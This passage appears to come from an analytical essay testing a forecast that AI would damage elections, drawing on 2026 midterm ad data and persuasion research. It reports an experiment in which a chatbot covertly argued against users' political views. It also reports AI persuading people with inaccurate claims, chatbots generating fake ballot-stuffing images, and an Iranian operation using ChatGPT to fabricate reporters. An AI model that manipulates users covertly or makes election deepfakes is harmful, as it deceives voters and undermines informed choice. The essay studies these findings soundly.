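Warnings about AI may also have reduced trust. Simon and Altay cite a study of the 2024 campaign in which four in five respondents were worried about AI's role in election misinformation, and those who followed more news about AI worried more. People who keep hearing that AI is corrupting elections may come to doubt the results even if they never see a deepfake. The German newspaper quiz was a kind of warning, and it reduced trust slightly. If alarm about AI caused most of the loss of trust, Haidt and Schmidt would have been right that trust would fall but wrong about the reason, and their essay would have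 contributed slightly to the loss.

The trust claim is worth taking seriously only if some evidence could count against it. Its defenders cannot treat many fakes as confirmation, few fakes as irrelevant and every fall in trust as caused by AI. If the claim is right, trust should have fallen faster after May 2023 among people who saw a lot of AI content than among similar people who saw little. People should also have become worse at recognising genuine footage, which researchers could check by showing the same real and fake clips to comparable samples each year. The claim would be wrong if trust changed at the same rate in both groups and people's ability to recognise genuine clips held steady through November 2024.

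An experiment on the platforms themselves would be better still, since heavy users of AI content may differ from other people in many ways. Before the 2020 election, researchers removed political advertisements from some users' Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks and, as Simon and Altay report, found no effect on polarisation or on how legitimate people thought the election was. Researchers could do the same with AI-made images and videos, including harmless ones, and ask both groups how far they trusted the news, how they felt about the other party and whether they believed a set of genuine recordings. They would need the platforms' cooperation and a reliable way to identify AI content. The experiment could show whether flooding works in the year it was run, but not how much damage it had done by November 2024.

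## Whether the forecast was wrong or only early

Haidt and Schmidt expected the damage to keep growing after the 2024 election, so someone who accepts the low counts from that year can still argue that the forecast was wrong only about timing. The prediction for 2024 would still have failed, but whether the error was only one of timing greatly affects what we should expect from later elections.

Kapoor, Narayanan, Simon and Altay think the limits they saw in 2024 will last, because better models do not give voters more time to follow politics or make partisans readier to believe the other side. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, argued that AI was unlikely to shape election results significantly in the near future. He also warned that it could steadily erode trust in institutions, which is much closer to what Haidt and Schmidt wrote. The Center for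 Democracy and Technology, the election-support organisation IFES and the Munich Security Conference tend instead to see 2024 as a vote that came before the tools and the habits of using them had matured.

Schmidt partly adopted this second view before the election, when he conceded that the worst might not come until the next one. The US midterms of November 2026 are therefore a fair test of his revised forecast. Haidt has kept up the general warning. Movieguide's *Expert Warns of Next Online Danger Coming for Kids* reports that he told USA Today that AI would "take all the pathways of harm from social media and multiply them". He was talking about children and addictive screens, so the remark doesn't show whether he thinks the political part of the forecast came true.

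### Whether AI persuades better than older methods

Campaign persuasion usually has very little effect, so AI would not need much effect to match it. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments in *The minimal persuasive effects of campaign contact in general elections* (2018) and estimated that the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Before the 2020 election, Minali Aggarwal and colleagues ran an eight-month online advertising experiment on about two million voters and found no effect on average turnout.

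Conversations with AI are much more persuasive, at least in experiments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the first study, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did. The AI moved people another 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues and researched them for about eight hours. The debaters then trained for eight more hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by one point, which could have been chance.

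The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the trained debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its lead disappeared. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

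These results support the prediction that AI would be a skilful manipulator, but by a different mechanism from the one in the essay. Haidt and Schmidt imagined charming hosts who knew each customer's tastes and weaknesses. Here the AI had no prior relationship with the participants and persuaded them by presenting many facts, or claims that looked like facts. Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on information. Charm may still work over a longer period, since nobody in these experiments had weeks to build a relationship.

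Most of the effect also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Anyone who wanted to change votes this way would have to reach people shortly before they voted or keep talking to them.

### A chatbot that people already use

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to the super-influencer. They built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters use it for four weeks to become familiar with it. Participants who already used another AI could transfer their preferences to it.

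For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The rest used an unmodified version, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument shifted support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the effect was 0.034 standard deviations, barely statistically significant. The single open conversation shifted support by 21 points.

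One reason is that the covert chatbot seldom had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and never with 40% of the participants assigned to it. Opportunities were rare even though the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and, after five weeks, added economic news and suggested topics to the platform.

But a lack of openings cannot be the whole explanation, because participants whose earlier conversations suggested many openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with few, and were no more persuaded. The messages were probably too slight. A covert conversation included a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. Participants still rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

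The gap between 1 point and 21 somewhat overstates the difference, because Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, while some of the covert messages were weeks old by the final survey. If the 21 points faded as quickly as the effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, about 3 would remain after ten months.

The experiment is evidence against Haidt and Schmidt's forecast for one kind of super-influencer, the helpful assistant that slips politics into everyday tasks. It is weaker evidence about a companion app whose users confide in it for hours. The instructions were also deliberately restrained, and a company could train a model to persuade rather than just instruct it to. On the other hand, few Americans have firm views on basic income, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a polarising issue or in a prominent election like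 those Haidt and Schmidt's forecast covered.

The two sets of experiments support only part of the manipulation claim. AI can change people's minds when they sit down to argue with it, but they have to be willing to listen, and strangers in a paid study are unusually willing. Kapoor and Narayanan's point about distribution therefore still holds, despite the finding that AI out-argues champions. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, showing that elections or voting came up in only about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026.

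That figure may understate how many voters AI reaches, because a person needs to ask about a candidate only once to be reached. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants' foundation, one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot. Twice as many had already received election details through an AI search summary, according to *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), an explainer from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Someone who asks a chatbot about a candidate is already paying attention, so whoever influences the answer does not have to compete for that attention. Consultants have started advising candidates on how to influence these answers.

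Campaigns may also approach voters directly. A Republican operative described AI agents that would phone people and try to win their votes, but Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (April 2026) listed this as a coming development. If such calls become common, the argument that limits on reach are permanent will look weaker than it did in 2024.

### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

The use of AI in American campaign advertising grew sharply between the 2024 and 2026 elections. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, detected less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made ads in the 2024 cycle. Its first count for the midterms found 33 ads and $19.7 million in spending by late May (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, 2026). By early September it had found 164 ads and just under $80 million (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*,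 2026). Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reported 220 ads by 11 October and spending of more than $137 million, of which Republican campaigns and committees accounted for 88%. After the election, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) put the total at $187 million.

Some of the growth during 2026 reflects better searching. In May the project relied mainly on disclaimers and news reports, because its staff had just begun examining ads for themselves. The project considers all its totals too low because many uses of AI are impossible to spot. But no plausible error in the 2024 figure would remove a difference this large.

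However, these totals are what sponsors spent on showing the ads, not on AI. By October they had spent an average of more than $600,000 per ad, and campaigns would probably have bought much of that airtime anyway and filled it with conventional attacks. The Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* reports that spending on all political ads had reached almost $3 billion by 9 August, so the AI ads identified by early September made up less than 3% of political ad spending.

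This pattern fits the view that distribution is the main obstacle. AI made the ads cheaper to produce, but they reached a mass audience because wealthy sponsors paid to distribute them.

The evidence on timing better supports the view that the forecast was early rather than wrong. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that campaigns had been slow to adopt AI video because they worried about ethics and their own supporters' reactions. If so, part of the restraint in 2024 was temporary. Some of the ads also resembled the videos Haidt and Schmidt had predicted. Xinhua described one that showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America".

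### Attack ads and deception

James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was a favourite target. In an ad from the Republican Senate committee, a lifelike AI Talarico reads out the candidate's old social media posts and adds admiring comments that he never made. The words "AI GENERATED" appear in small, faint letters in a corner. The posts were genuine and the committee did not hide its sponsorship, so this was mostly a conventional attack ad that used AI to impersonate the candidate. A viewer who missed the label could still have believed that Talarico made the invented comments.

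Other ads in the same race had more invented content. An ad from the campaign of Ken Paxton, Talarico's opponent, showed Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon while delivering a fabricated monologue on God and gender. PolitiFact reported that a group called Citizens for Sanity posted six AI videos mocking Talarico over several days.

An ad in New York came closer to straightforward deception. It showed Governor Kathy Hochul walking with New York City Mayor Zohran Mamdani and telling him not to say "affordable". Hochul never told him that, and Walker (2026) noted in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* that the ad carried no disclaimer.

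In May, 48% of the ads that the Wesleyan project had found disclosed their use of AI, but by October only 27% did, according to Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*. The 73% without labels cannot all be counted as deepfakes, because some sponsors used AI only to replace stock footage such as a handshake. Counting the deceptive ads would require separating invented speech and events from harmless illustration, as Kapoor and Narayanan did for 2024.

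A label may not matter much for the trust claim, because that claim also covers obvious fakes. Ridout shared Haidt and Schmidt's fear and warned Rogelberg that voters would be tempted to say "I don't know what to believe anymore", but he gave no measurement of this.

### Chatbot safeguards and foreign operations

People who wanted to deceive voters secretly also had capable tools. The Brennan Center tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and again in October. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) explained that the chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but that most failed to recognise AI-made images, audio and video, including their own. According to Xinhua, the centre also found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok did not refuse to make pictures of election workers stuffing ballot boxes or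 of large numbers of noncitizens voting.

These tests show how easily someone could have made such a picture, but not how many people did so or who saw the results.

The operatives behind an Iranian operation that OpenAI reported in October 2026 also had a plan for reaching readers. They used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write news stories under their names, and tried to place almost 100 of the stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the copy read so authentically that "legitimate outlets" published it. Unlike Russia's CopyCop in 2024, the Iranian operation relied on the audience and reputation of real publications, which suggests that AI can sometimes help with distribution.

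But a hundred stories spread across the world is a small operation, and how many people read or believed them is unknown. The operation was exposed during the campaign, but American voters may not have been its main target. OpenAI could catch these operatives because they used its own product. It could not have monitored a group running a downloaded model in the same way.

Detection may also have become harder for political reasons. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who said that cooperation between the federal government, the states and technology companies had weakened before the midterms. A lack of exposed operations in 2026 would therefore be weaker evidence of safety than it was in 2024.

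The evidence published since the vote on 3 November mostly concerns volume. Deck's $187 million measures spending, not whether the ads changed minds. Three weeks after the election, Velez and colleagues reported that only about 0.7% of conversations on their platform had concerned the midterms, but their experiment did not test campaign ads.

The most important uses of AI in the 2026 midterms may stay unknown until 2027 or later. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* pointed out that Trump's 2016 campaign had seemed to neglect data, and that its heavy use of digital advertising became clear only afterwards. This is a fair reason to delay a verdict on 2026, but anyone who decides that the 2026 election also came too soon should say which election would count against the forecast.
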